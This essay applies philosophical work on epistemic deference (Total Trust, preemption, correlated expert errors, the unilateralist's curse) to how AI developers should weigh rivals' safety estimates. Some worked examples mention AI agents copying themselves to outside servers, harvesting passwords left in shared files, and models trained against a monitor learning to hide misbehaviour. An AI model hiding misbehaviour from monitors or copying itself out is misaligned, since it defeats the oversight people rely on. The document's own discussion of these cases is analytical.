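A developer might be able to defer to a rival without copying its estimates. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for this that is weaker than Elga's expert rule. The paper starts from the idea that good advisors are often modest, meaning that they aren't certain their own credences are the ones to follow. The expert rule can't accommodate modesty because it allows no disagreement. If Cedar supposes that Alder's credences are the right ones to follow, Cedar is certain of that claim under the supposition, but a modest Alder is not, so the two disagree about it.

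A rule like the one for gurus solves this problem but lets in some terrible advisors. Suppose Cedar has a credence of 0.5 that a safeguard works, and everyone knows that Alder gives a credence of 0.2 to whichever answer is true. If Alder were told its own credence, it could work out that the answer it thought less likely is correct. Cedar could do the same if told Alder's credence. Their credences would then match, as the rule requires. But nobody would want to rely on Alder's actual opinion, which is reliably wrong.

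Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to someone if, for any decision, you would rather use her credences than your own. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. Only the probabilities come from her, so Cedar needn't accept Alder's view of how much risk is tolerable. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

> E_C(D | E_A(D) ≥ t) ≥ t

D is any quantity, such as the damage in dollars that the training method will cause, and t is any threshold. E_C and E_A are Cedar's and Alder's estimates of D, which are averages of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. If Cedar supposes that Alder's estimate is at least t, Cedar's own estimate must be at least t. For example, if Cedar learns only that Alder expects at least $1 billion in damage, Cedar should expect at least $1 billion too. The same condition implies that if Cedar learns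 only that Alder's estimate is at most some figure, Cedar's should also be at most that figure. For a claim that is true or false, the estimates are credences.

The condition leaves some room for independent thought, so even someone who is clearly the worse judge may have something to contribute. *Local Trust*, a post that explains the theory for general readers, describes a weather forecaster called Alice, who is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% confident of rain. Before hearing her forecast, you give rain a 40% chance. If you learn that she is at least 75% confident, you move to 75%. But if you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, you move only to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still let her decide whether to bet on rain rather than decide without hearing from her, but you would do better still to hear her forecast, adjust it and decide for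 yourself.

Dorst and colleagues show that you have Total Trust in someone exactly when you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, proves a version of this result more directly, using a measure that covers all of a person's estimates at once.

For AI companies, the condition of total trust is most likely to fail when the superior's risk estimates are low. Suppose Alder always estimates a project's risk at either 5% or 40%, and Cedar has concluded that projects Alder puts at 5% fail 8% of the time. Cedar is considering projects that are worthwhile only if the risk is below 6%. If Cedar used Alder's estimates, it would approve every project rated at 5%, even though it thinks all of these are too dangerous. Cedar would do better to reject every project than to let Alder's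 credences decide, so it doesn't totally trust Alder, even if Alder is very good at telling riskier projects from safer ones. Commercial pressure tends to push estimates down, and low estimates are the ones that permit a launch. A weaker developer should therefore be most careful about copying a superior's risk estimate when that estimate is low.

### Preemption and the argument from track records

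So far Cedar's own evidence has kept some influence on its conclusion. On the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view, it should have none. In this debate, an authority is someone you judge more likely than yourself to reach the truth on some subject. Zagzebski's thesis, called preemption, is that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and is not just added to them (Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). You still have your other reasons, but you don't use them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) gives the example of a driver who stops at a traffic light because the law requires it. She still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these considerations in deciding to stop. Cedar would likewise still have its safety analysis, but would give it no weight.

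The main argument for preemption is about track records, and Zagzebski takes it from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics. Raz imagines someone who forms his own opinion first and then gives extra weight to the authority's. When he ends up agreeing with the authority, he is wrong as rarely as the authority is, but when he still sides with himself, he is wrong as often as he was before. He would therefore make fewer mistakes by following the authority every time.

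Always deferring to a more accurate developer can produce more correct answers than deferring most of the time. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions Alder is right 90% of the time and Cedar 70%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree on 34, and Alder will be right about 27 of those. If Cedar always follows Alder, it gets 90 questions right. If it keeps its own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, it gets 85.

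Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats had to predict whether a light would flash red or green. When green came up 75% of the time, the rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time. The people chose green about 75% of the time, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time if they couldn't tell which flashes would be green.

But Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available. Without that assumption the argument fails, because a developer can choose when to dissent rather than doing so at random. Suppose that in 6 of the 34 disagreements Cedar has seen an incident that Alder hasn't, and that Cedar is right in 5 of those 6. If Cedar keeps its own answer in those 6 cases and follows Alder in the rest, it will get 94 questions right, more than Alder does. The argument is weaker still for estimates of a quantity, where Cedar can give most of the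 weight to Alder's figure and some to its own.

### Reasons that a superior has already weighed

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a more limited kind of preemption, which doesn't depend on track records. They use an idea from the theory of knowledge called an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that some evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support. Suppose some widgets look red to you, and then a colleague tells you that a red lamp is shining on them. You can no longer judge their colour by how they look, and looking again won't help, although she hasn't shown that they aren't red.

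Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an authority's opinion gives a layperson a reason to adopt the authority's belief, and also a reason to think that someone more competent has already evaluated the layperson's own evidence. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, reconstructs their argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose Cedar learns that Alder's credence is 5% and then gives its own evidence a little extra weight. Its credence will now differ slightly from 5%. But Cedar has good reason to think that Alder assessed the same evidence, and more, with greater skill, so it has good reason to think that 5% is more accurate than its new figure. Preferring a figure that it considers less accurate would be irrational, so Cedar should have given its own evidence no extra weight.

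Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* makes the argument depend on three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the authority hasn't considered, that the authority's opinion rests on matters outside the authority's field, or that the same evidence would reasonably support several different answers.

A pupil who learns about relativity from Einstein's work meets all three conditions. A developer will rarely meet even the first, because companies keep most of their logs secret from each other. Cedar knows that Alder hasn't seen the agent that copied itself, so by Constantin and Grundmann's standard that incident still counts as evidence for Cedar. But Alder has already taken into account the public tests that both companies have read, so if Cedar raises or lowers Alder's figure because of them, it counts them twice.

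Cedar may also be too competent for the argument to apply. Hexsel limits it to laypeople facing someone with vastly more knowledge, and excludes most philosophers from the class of authorities because they probably don't have enough true beliefs about philosophy. Jäger adds that someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Grundmann considers the objection that if one of the moral philosophers Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot was slightly more reliable, it would have been a disaster for philosophy if the other had simply deferred. He replies that such rivals usually have arguments and insights they haven't fully shared, so the conditions for preemption don't hold, but that deference would be appropriate if they had shared everything and could tell which of them was better. Frontier developers are much more like Williams and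 Foot than like a pupil and Einstein.

### Objections to preemption

Jäger objects that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. That was probably wise, but the instructor may never have considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good. Constantin and Grundmann can accept this, since they exempt evidence that the layperson has reason to think the authority ignored. They and Jäger disagree about what the layperson should assume when he doesn't know whether the authority considered his evidence. A developer shouldn't have to assume anything, because it can send the rival a list of its evidence and ask which items are new.

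A second case concerns evidence that anyone can collect. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain evening, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky that evening and doesn't see it. Constantin and Grundmann allow the layperson to trust her eyes, because they think a comet's visibility is no longer a matter for astronomers once anyone can look. Jäger finds this explanation odd, because the astronomer would then also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet. It seems simpler to say that the layperson has evidence the astronomer lacked when making the prediction. On either account, a small developer that runs an agreed test and gets a clear result need not defer to a larger one that predicted a different result.

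Other objections concern cases where the two developers agree. Suppose Cedar already believes, for a good reason, that a safeguard works, and then learns that Alder believes it too. According to preemption, Cedar should stop relying on its own reason. Jäger calls this a step backwards, and his earlier article, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), describes such cases as especially troublesome for Zagzebski. Jäger reports that the philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues that an authority's word and an independent reason together support a belief better than the authority's word alone.

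Whether Dormandy is right about a particular case depends on what evidence the authority has seen. Suppose Alder's approval makes Cedar 90% confident that the safeguard works. Cedar has also run a test whose result is three times as likely if the safeguard works as if it doesn't. If Alder knew nothing about this test or any like it, Cedar should multiply its odds of 9 to 1 by 3, which makes it about 96% confident. If Alder's approval was already based on the test, Cedar should stay at 90%. Even then, Cedar benefits from keeping its own reason, because it will still have the test as evidence if it later discovers that Alder's approval was careless or dishonest.

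Lackey's criticism is about how people choose their authorities. Zagzebski counts someone as an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you will do better by believing what they believe. A person who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely make that judgment about their leaders, because the group's beliefs shaped her idea of good judgment. The more isolated the group, the more likely its beliefs are to survive her reflection. Jäger answers that these leaders aren't authorities if the word applies only to people who really are better placed to know, but admits that this doesn't help anyone who has picked the wrong leader. A similar problem can arise at AI companies, though they aren't cults, because many of their founders and researchers learned the field from one another. Cedar might rate Alder highly mainly because the two companies make the same assumptions. If Cedar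 then discarded its own analysis, it would lose its best chance of noticing a mistake they share.

A person can also choose a real authority and be harmed by deferring to it. Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, applies this objection to the newer versions of preemption too. Hexsel describes one of the cases, a gynaecologist who used his medical standing to assault patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, preemption seems to require her to believe him, because the question is medical. Hexsel replies that the patient should defer to what the doctor believes, and he doesn't believe what he is telling her. Her reasons for thinking he is lying aren't medical, so she may use them.

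This reply works when there are visible signs of a lie. A company often sees no such signs in a rival's reassuring statement, and the rival may gain if others adopt its methods, buy its models or relax their own precautions. If Alder would have said the same thing while believing the opposite, Cedar can't learn from the statement what Alder believes, and so can't defer to it.

Lackey also suggests that a layperson could follow the authority except when she is sure that the authority is wrong. Hexsel objects that laypeople are often sure but mistaken. Kruger and Dunning found that their weakest students thought they were better than average, which supports Hexsel's objection. Cedar needs a better test than its own certainty, such as whether it can point to evidence that Alder hasn't seen.

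### When a superior makes an outrageous claim

Preemption is hardest to defend when an authority says something that seems obviously false. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, and Lackey discusses a trusted pastor who declares that women are morally inferior to men. Lackey points out that if the pastor's word replaces all your other reasons on the subject, you have no reasons left to reject it. Zagzebski answers that you can stop regarding the person as an authority. Grundmann, who also defends preemption, thinks this answer fails because if your own reasons on the subject count for nothing, they can't count against the authority.

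Grundmann's own solution is that an authority replaces only your reasons within her field. You may still use three other kinds of evidence:

- *Social evidence* is what other people think, especially other specialists. If 4,000 pills an hour were a normal prescription, you would have heard of it.
- *Analytic evidence* comes from logic and the meanings of words. You don't need to be a biologist to reject a biological theory that contradicts itself.
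- *Evidence from other fields* can count against a claim that has consequences there. Physics makes it very unlikely that a storm would pick up potatoes and nothing else.

Grundmann applies this to eight outrageous claims and finds that a layperson could reject six of them. The exceptions are versions of the pills and pastor cases in which the listener lives in an isolated community and can't find out what other specialists think. Grundmann grants that it would then be rational to believe the doctor and the pastor. This is hard to accept, especially in the pastor's case, because ordinary experience of men and women seems good enough to refute him.

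Grundmann also argues that a view of deference shouldn't let people reject every claim that sounds absurd, because some of them are true. For example, if a rope that fits tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it would be about 1.9 metres (12 divided by 2π) from the ground on average, but most people say it would be almost no distance away. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers her the chance to switch. Switching would raise her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but about 85% of people stay with their first choice.

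Now suppose Alder makes two claims that Cedar's staff find outrageous. The first is that Alder's new agent has no chance of ever disobeying an instruction, because it passed 300 tests without a failure. Cedar can reject this even if Alder knows far more about agents, because the mistake is in the statistics. An agent with a 1% chance of disobeying in each test would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the tests are some evidence that the risk is low but can't show that it is zero.

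The second claim is that developers make their models more dangerous when they penalise them for misbehaviour that a monitor detects. A penalised model might learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping. Cedar's engineers think the claim is ridiculous, since a penalty is supposed to discourage misbehaviour. Their objections all come from their own ideas about training, the subject on which Cedar considers Alder superior. If Grundmann is right, they shouldn't dismiss the claim just because it sounds absurd to them. They can ask whether researchers at other companies accept it, whether Alder contradicts itself, and whether Alder would profit if its rivals stopped using penalties. If other superior developers reject the claim, Cedar has to weigh conflicting authorities. Cedar may also use any unpublished results it has in which penalties made models safer, since Alder hasn't considered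 them.

Elga would also let Cedar count its own astonishment against a claim by Alder, provided Cedar already had reason to think that Alder is usually wrong when its claims astonish Cedar. Grundmann would object that the astonishment comes from the same reasons that Alder's opinion has defeated. Cedar could settle the matter without relying on those reasons by checking the last ten claims by Alder that Cedar's engineers called ridiculous. If seven were true, the engineers' ridicule is a poor reason to doubt the next one. If only one was true, it is a good reason, whether or not anyone can explain why.

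Grundmann adds that when a lot is at stake, a layperson may need a second opinion before she acts. This applies as much to unsurprising advice as to outrageous advice. A company is likely to seek a second opinion when a superior says something strange, but to forget when the superior says what it hoped to hear.

### What to do with the weaker developer's own analysis

Cedar could discard its safety analysis, add it to Alder's, or keep it as a check on Alder and pass it on. On Zagzebski's view, Cedar should stop relying on the analysis, which makes sense if Alder has already seen everything in it. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, an earlier paper by Lackey, rejects both always adding one's own reasons to an authority's and always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's. This seems right for AI companies. Cedar should add the evidence that Alder lacks and leave out what Alder has already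 weighed. Most safety analyses contain some of each, so Cedar has to go through its own item by item.

A weaker analysis can also be valuable to the industry even when it is usually wrong. Suppose Alder has approved 100 safeguards, 10 of which have a serious flaw that it missed. Cedar's cruder analysis flags 4 of those 10, but also 18 of the 90 sound ones, so only 4 of the 22 safeguards it flags (18%) are flawed. When Cedar's analysis conflicts with Alder's approval, Cedar should therefore think that Alder is probably right.

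But if Cedar keeps quiet out of respect for Alder, all 10 flaws will remain. If it reports the 22 alarms and Alder checks each one properly, they can find 4 of the flaws, though the other 18 checks will find nothing. An alarm should also make Cedar somewhat more worried, since the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to 18%. Cedar can defer to Alder about what is probably true and still insist that Alder look again.

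This only works if Cedar finishes its analysis before reading Alder's, since an analyst who knows that the leading company found nothing will tend to find nothing too. Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority and Thinking for Oneself*, says that laypeople should defer to experts, but that it would be a catastrophe for knowledge if they stopped thinking for themselves altogether. The danger is greater among a handful of developers, because if the weaker ones all copy the leader, nobody is left to catch its mistakes.

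Cedar also needs its own analysis to judge whether Alder still deserves deference. If it keeps dated records of its original estimates and Alder's, it can later score both and see whether the gap in accuracy is growing or closing. If it recorded only Alder's estimates, it would have no way to discover that it had caught up.

When Cedar sends Alder its analysis, it should include the evidence as well as the conclusion. "We think the risk is 30%" gives Alder little reason to change its mind, since Alder considers Cedar the worse judge. Logs of an agent copying itself to an outside server are just as informative whoever collected them, provided they are genuine. If Cedar can't send the logs directly to a rival, it can share them through an embedded evaluator.

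It also matters whether Alder explains its estimate. Jäger thinks that a good authority often behaves like Socrates, who helped people see how their own reasons fitted together instead of telling them what to believe. If Alder merely repeats that the risk is 5%, Cedar will have to defer again next time. If Alder explains that it has seen 40 agents copy themselves and traced every case to the same harmless bug, Cedar can look for that bug in its own logs. Cedar may find the bug and lower its estimate, or discover that its agent did something Alder has never seen.

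## Weighing several developers and less competent ones

Cedar had only one superior to consider, but a developer usually hears several opinions, some from better judges than itself and some from worse ones. A developer can reasonably keep its opinion when a superior disagrees, if enough others share that opinion. The number needed depends on how those others reached it.

### Siding with the majority against a better judge

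Frances imagines that you believe a claim and then see a poll of 2,300 of your superiors on the subject. Of these, 2,200 agree with you, 50 disagree and 50 have suspended judgment. You then meet a dozen more superiors, who know the poll results and still reject the claim. Frances thinks you may keep all or nearly all of your confidence. A dozen people are much more likely to have made a mistake than 2,200 are, unless you have reason to think the dozen are vastly better judges than everyone in the poll.

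Strong evidence can matter little to someone who already has a lot of it. Frances compares the dissenters to a thousand white swans, which are good evidence that all swans are white but hardly affect the opinion of a traveller who has already seen 400,000.

In another of Frances's cases, 200 people add up lists of two-digit numbers in a minute. One is a much better mathematician than the others, who are roughly equal in ability. You and 191 others get 540 for one list. The mathematician gets 530 and sticks to that answer after learning the results. Frances sees no good reason for you to become appreciably less confident in 540.

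If people make their mistakes independently, very few of them can outweigh an expert. Suppose the answer must be 540 or 530. The friend, who is right 99.9% of the time, says 530, and the others, who are each right 90% of the time, say 540. His answer multiplies the odds of 530 by 999, and each of theirs multiplies the odds of 540 by 9. Four people are enough to outweigh him, because 9⁴ is 6,561.

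However, the friend also knows about the other 191 people. Frances replies that the friend has made a second mistake, either underestimating how unlikely it is that so many people would make the same error or overrating his own arithmetic. That is possible, since he is your superior at adding but not necessarily at weighing opinions. But a good mathematician should see that 192 people won't reach the same wrong total by chance. If he still says 530, he may have noticed a problem such as a smudged 30 that nearly everyone read as 40.

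Suppose a flaw like that affects 1 list in 10,000, and that your friend gets 530 by an ordinary slip 1 time in 100. You should be 99.99% confident in 540 before he tells you his answer, and about 99% confident after he says 530. He then sees the results and redoes the sum. If he had slipped, he would have a 5% chance of repeating the error and standing by it, compared with a 50% chance of standing firm if he had found a real flaw. If he still says 530, the odds of 540 are therefore divided by 10, and your confidence should fall to about 91%. You still think he is probably wrong, but the chance that you are wrong has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11.

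Frances's friend doesn't redo the sum, as far as the story goes. Because he knows he is good at maths, he concludes that the others made an odd error. His persistence is then better evidence about his self-confidence than about the list, so you can stay close to 99%. A developer in the majority should therefore find out whether a dissenting superior has rerun its analysis since learning that it was alone.

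### When several developers count as one

No AI company can poll 2,200 superiors, because the field has only a handful of frontier developers. Frances notes that the unanimous dissent of three superiors would worry people much less than the dissent of 97% of a thousand. Frances also requires members of the majority to have reached their opinions independently. AI developers don't meet this condition, because they share staff, tests, research and commercial pressures.

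Opinions can depend on each other even if nobody copies. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, each right 90% of the time. Millions of people use one method and say that a certain chick is male. One person uses the other method and says it is female. If nobody ever misapplies a method, everyone who uses the first one will give the same answer, even if they have never met, so an onlooker should give the two answers equal credence.

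Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted that people would agree. If you were certain that they would, the second opinion adds nothing, as with Goldman's blind follower. Many opinions are only partly dependent, such as those of students who make the same mistakes because their teacher explained some topics badly. Suppose one developer publishes an argument that a safeguard works and a second developer finds it convincing. The second developer's opinion adds much less if they would probably have found a bad argument convincing too.

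Lackey objects that someone who copies an answer may first have checked that its source was reliable, which makes the answer more credible. Barnett agrees, but points out that the extra evidence comes from the check. If you already know that the copier vetted the source, the copied answer adds no further evidence.

Suppose Alder and three other developers believe that a safeguard works, and each is right 80% of the time on such questions. Birch, which is right 95% of the time and errs independently of them, says that it doesn't work. An observer who initially gave the safeguard a 50% chance of working should reach very different conclusions depending on whether the four developers' mistakes have a common cause.

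| Source of the four developers' errors | Factor by which their agreement multiplies the odds that the safeguard works | Credence that it works, after Birch's dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own mistakes | 256 | 93% |
| Half from a flaw in a test they all use, half from their own mistakes | 5.6 | 23% |
| Entirely from the shared test | 4 | 17% |

In the middle row, the shared test misleads all four companies 10% of the time. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the chance that all four are wrong together rises from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 10. Their four opinions then provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, so the observer should side with Birch.

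*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies AI models used as judges, gives a formula for the effective number of opinions in a group of *n* whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, six developers count as about 1.7 independent opinions, and no group can count as more than 2. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same ceiling of 1/ρ for human experts. Even Frances's 2,200 superiors would count as only 2 if their errors had the same correlation of 0.5. The formula is a rough guide, because the correlation doesn't show how often everyone errs at once. In the middle row of the table, the correlation is about 0.44, so the formula gives 1.7 opinions instead of 1.2.

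Unanimity is especially misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the variables that determine their answers, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5, about once in 66.

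A developer can't easily avoid this problem by consulting several AI models instead of several companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 between different models' errors on estimation questions, once extreme items no longer dominate the result. The correlation was not noticeably higher between models from the same family. At that level of correlation, consulting any number of models is less useful than consulting two independent ones.

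Some kinds of dependence make agreement more valuable. Barnett imagines two people with complementary skills, each right five times out of six, who are never wrong about the same question, so whenever they agree, they must be right. Developers are unlikely to complement each other this perfectly, but a company that studies models' internal workings should learn more from one that attacks models from outside than from another that also studies their internal workings.

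### Weighing opinions by how surprising they are

Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement: Why Not Bayesianism?*, recommends a rule that takes both competence and dependence into account:

> new credence = c₁ + λ₂(c₂ − μ₂) + λ₃(c₃ − μ₃) + …

Your own credence is c₁. Each other person reports a credence c, and μ is the credence you expected them to report. The weight λ measures how much independent insight that person adds beyond yours and that of the people you have already counted.

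In Mulligan's example, three equally successful racehorse bettors, including you, all give a horse an 80% chance of winning. You and one of the others judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race. You expected that bettor to report 80%, so the report doesn't change your credence. The third uses a mathematical system, which you expected to give about 40%. If you give the third bettor's report a weight of 0.30, your credence should rise to 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 92%, although nobody disagreed with you.

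Under this rule, even a superior's opinion can deserve no weight. If two weather forecasters use the same radar data and neither could have misread it, the smarter one's conclusion tells the other nothing new. Mulligan admits this is an idealisation, because in practice a second forecaster can catch errors.

The rule also explains why commercial interest matters more to some statements than to others. Everyone expects a company with a product to launch to call it safe, so hearing it say so should barely change their minds. But if the company says the product is dangerous, they should pay much more attention. When five companies with similar products all say that the risk is low, an observer who expected this learns very little.

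### Deferring to two superiors at once

Suppose Cedar considers both Alder and Birch its superiors on whether a training method will cause a catastrophic failure. It would like to adopt Alder's credence if it hears only from Alder, adopt Birch's if it hears only from Birch, and take an average if it hears from both and they differ. This seems modest, but Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that it is impossible. Let r be the claim that the failure will happen, C be Cedar's credence, and A and B be the credences that Alder and Birch report. No set of credences that obeys the laws of probability can meet all four of these conditions:

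1. C(A = B) < 1. Cedar isn't certain that the two companies will report the same figure.
2. C(r | A = a) = a, whatever figure a Alder reports.
3. C(r | B = b) = b, whatever figure b Birch reports.
4. C(r | A = a, B = b) = αa + βb, where the weights α and β are positive, add up to 1 and stay the same for all figures.

Schwarz, in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, gives a simple explanation, which starts from an unusually low figure. Suppose neither company ever reports a risk below 10%. Alder reports 10%, and Cedar hasn't yet heard from Birch. By the second condition, Cedar's credence should be 10%. But Cedar thinks there is a 25% chance that Birch will report 50%, and otherwise Birch will report 10% as well. If Cedar plans to give the two figures equal weight, it expects to end up at 30% in the first case and at 10% in the second. Its credence now should therefore be

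> 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%

It can't be both 10% and 15%. No report is lower than Alder's, so any chance that Birch disagrees raises the average. Cedar can avoid the contradiction only by being certain that Birch will report 10% whenever Alder does, and that Alder will whenever Birch does. The same argument then applies to the next lowest figure, and so on up the scale, so Cedar must be certain that the two companies always agree.

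Gallow traces the problem to the assumption that each expert's figure is an unbiased estimate of the other's. A very low figure from Alder suggests that Birch's will be low too, but probably not quite as low.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. *How to serve two epistemic masters* (Wroński and Gyenis, 2024), which shares its title with Schwarz's blog post, extends the result to every rule that always lands strictly between two differing opinions and keeps a figure on which both experts agree. The proof assumes that each expert has finitely many possible figures. The paper also shows that the theorem can matter very little in practice. In one example, the experts disagree only 4% of the time, and you can defer perfectly to one of them while staying within 0.2 percentage points of the other. In another, the experts always disagree, and the gap grows to about 13 points.

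Multiplying the experts' odds instead of averaging their credences sometimes lets you defer completely to both, because the result can lie outside the range of their opinions. It fails, for example, if one expert only ever reports 70% or 80% and the other only 60% or 90%. When the first reports 80%, multiplying by the other's odds always gives more than 80%, so you can't adopt 80% when you hear only the first expert's report. Wroński and Gyenis find it troubling that whether you can defer to one expert depends on what another might say.

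### What to do when two superiors disagree

Gallow suggests two solutions. One is to rank the experts, follow the higher-ranked one whenever they disagree, and use the other's opinion only to predict the higher-ranked expert's opinion. The other is not to defer fully to either expert alone. In Gallow's example, two forecasters each give rain a chance of either 1/3 or 2/3. If one forecasts 1/3, you might move only to 5/12, and then to 1/3 if the other also forecasts 1/3.

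The second approach suits developers better, since Cedar rarely has good enough evidence to rank Alder above Birch on every question. When Cedar has heard only Alder's 10%, it should make some allowance for what Birch may say. Once it has also heard Birch's 50%, it should find out why the two figures differ instead of applying a fixed formula. Schwarz himself gets around the theorem by letting the method of combining opinions vary with the case.

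If Alder and Birch read the same test results differently, a figure near 30% is reasonable. If outcomes favoured Birch in 14 of their 20 past disputes, Cedar might give Birch 70% of the weight and arrive at 38%. But if both companies started from 5% and each then found separate evidence of danger, the rule for combining independent evidence gives about 68%, higher than either company's estimate. Cedar could therefore be badly wrong if it averaged the figures without asking whether the companies relied on the same evidence. It may also find that its superiors disagree about only one step of the argument, and that one of them is clearly the better judge of it.

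### What a less competent developer's opinion is worth

Someone less likely than you to be right may still be right more often than not. If you had no opinion of your own, you would treat that person's view as some evidence, and it is still evidence after you have made up your mind.

Suppose Alder is 90% confident that a system is safe, and a weaker developer whose errors are independent of Alder's gives a yes-or-no answer. The table shows how confident Alder should be after hearing it.

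| How often the weaker developer is right | If it says "safe" | If it says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 79% |
| 60% | 93% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% |

A developer that is right 60% of the time should change Alder's view only slightly, and one that is right half the time shouldn't change it at all. The developer in the bottom row is wrong so often that its agreement should make Alder less confident. This could happen if a company judges agents by how few alarms they set off, and the most dangerous agents are also the best at avoiding alarms. If that company calls Alder's agent safe, Alder should wonder whether the agent is just good at avoiding alarms.

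Few sources are that reliably wrong, and Alder needs a record of a source's answers to settled questions before it treats it that way. If Alder counts every past disagreement as the other company's mistake, it is bootstrapping, because it assumes its own answers were right. A company that calls every product safe is uninformative rather than reliably wrong, because it would give the same verdict whether or not the product was safe.

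Alder can discount a competent inferior's dissent if it can see how the inferior's disadvantage caused its mistake. For example, Cedar may have tested an old version of the system, before Alder fixed its main fault. If Alder finds no such explanation, it can't assume one exists just because it is usually the better judge. Cedar's inexperience may even help if it leads Cedar to try something Alder's experts would consider pointless.

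### A warning that should move a stronger developer

Suppose Alder is about to release an agent and puts the chance that it has a serious security flaw at 2%. Cedar, which is much less skilled at security, tells Alder that the agent is unsafe. Mulligan's approach requires Alder to ask how likely Cedar would be to say this if the flaw existed, and how likely if it didn't. Cedar calls 80% of flawed agents unsafe, but also 40% of sound ones, so its opinion alone doubles the odds of a flaw. Alder should therefore raise its estimate only from 2% to about 4%.

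Now suppose Cedar explains that its customers run agents from several companies on the same network, and that a test copy of Alder's agent picked up passwords that another company's agent had left in a shared file. Alder has only ever tested its agent alone. Alder thinks there was a 30% chance of Cedar's customers seeing this if the flaw exists and a 2% chance if it doesn't, so a confirmed incident would multiply the odds by 15. Cedar makes mistakes, however, and Alder thinks there is a 2% chance that it would report such an incident when none had happened. The report therefore multiplies the odds by

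> (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02) / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 7.9

Alder's credence that the agent is unsafe should rise from 2% to about 14%. If Alder then confirms the incident in the logs, its credence should rise to about 23%. Cedar's opinion that the agent is unsafe rests on the same incident, so Alder shouldn't also double the odds in response to that opinion. Alder can remain certain throughout that it is better at security than Cedar.

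Two more small developers may then send Alder the same warning. If each has seen a separate incident on its own customers' networks and is as reliable as Cedar, the three unconfirmed reports together should raise Alder's credence from 2% to about 91%. If the other two have only passed on Cedar's report, Alder should stay at 14%.

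## Deciding whether to proceed when the ranking is uncertain

A developer can't decide what to do from a credence alone. Alder may settle on a 14% chance that its agent has a serious flaw and still have to decide whether to release it. The decision is harder if other companies could release a similar agent, because Alder's caution achieves nothing if one of them does.

Suppose five developers have each trained a model that could help people make vaccines or pathogens, and each is considering publishing the weights. Once one developer publishes, nobody can take the weights back, and it hardly matters which developer it was. This is a unilateralist situation, in which any single member of a group can bring about an outcome that affects everyone.

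### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several people can start a project alone, harmful projects go ahead too often, even if everyone involved wants what is best for all. This is called the unilateralist's curse. In one of the paper's historical examples, the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

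In the model, N agents each estimate the value of a project whose true value is V*. Each estimate is V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If V* is negative, an agent correctly holds back when its error is no greater than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

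> P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If the true value of going ahead is −1, in arbitrary units, and the errors in the agents' estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one agent working alone would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 29% with two agents, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty.

These agents' estimates are right on average, but the most favourable estimate decides what happens, and it tends to be too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth. The reverse happens if any one member can block a project, because the least favourable estimate then decides, and it tends to be too low. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where a single permanent member can veto a resolution that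 all the others support.

People don't correct for the curse enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants usually went ahead if the project looked even slightly better than the alternative, although others might have known more.

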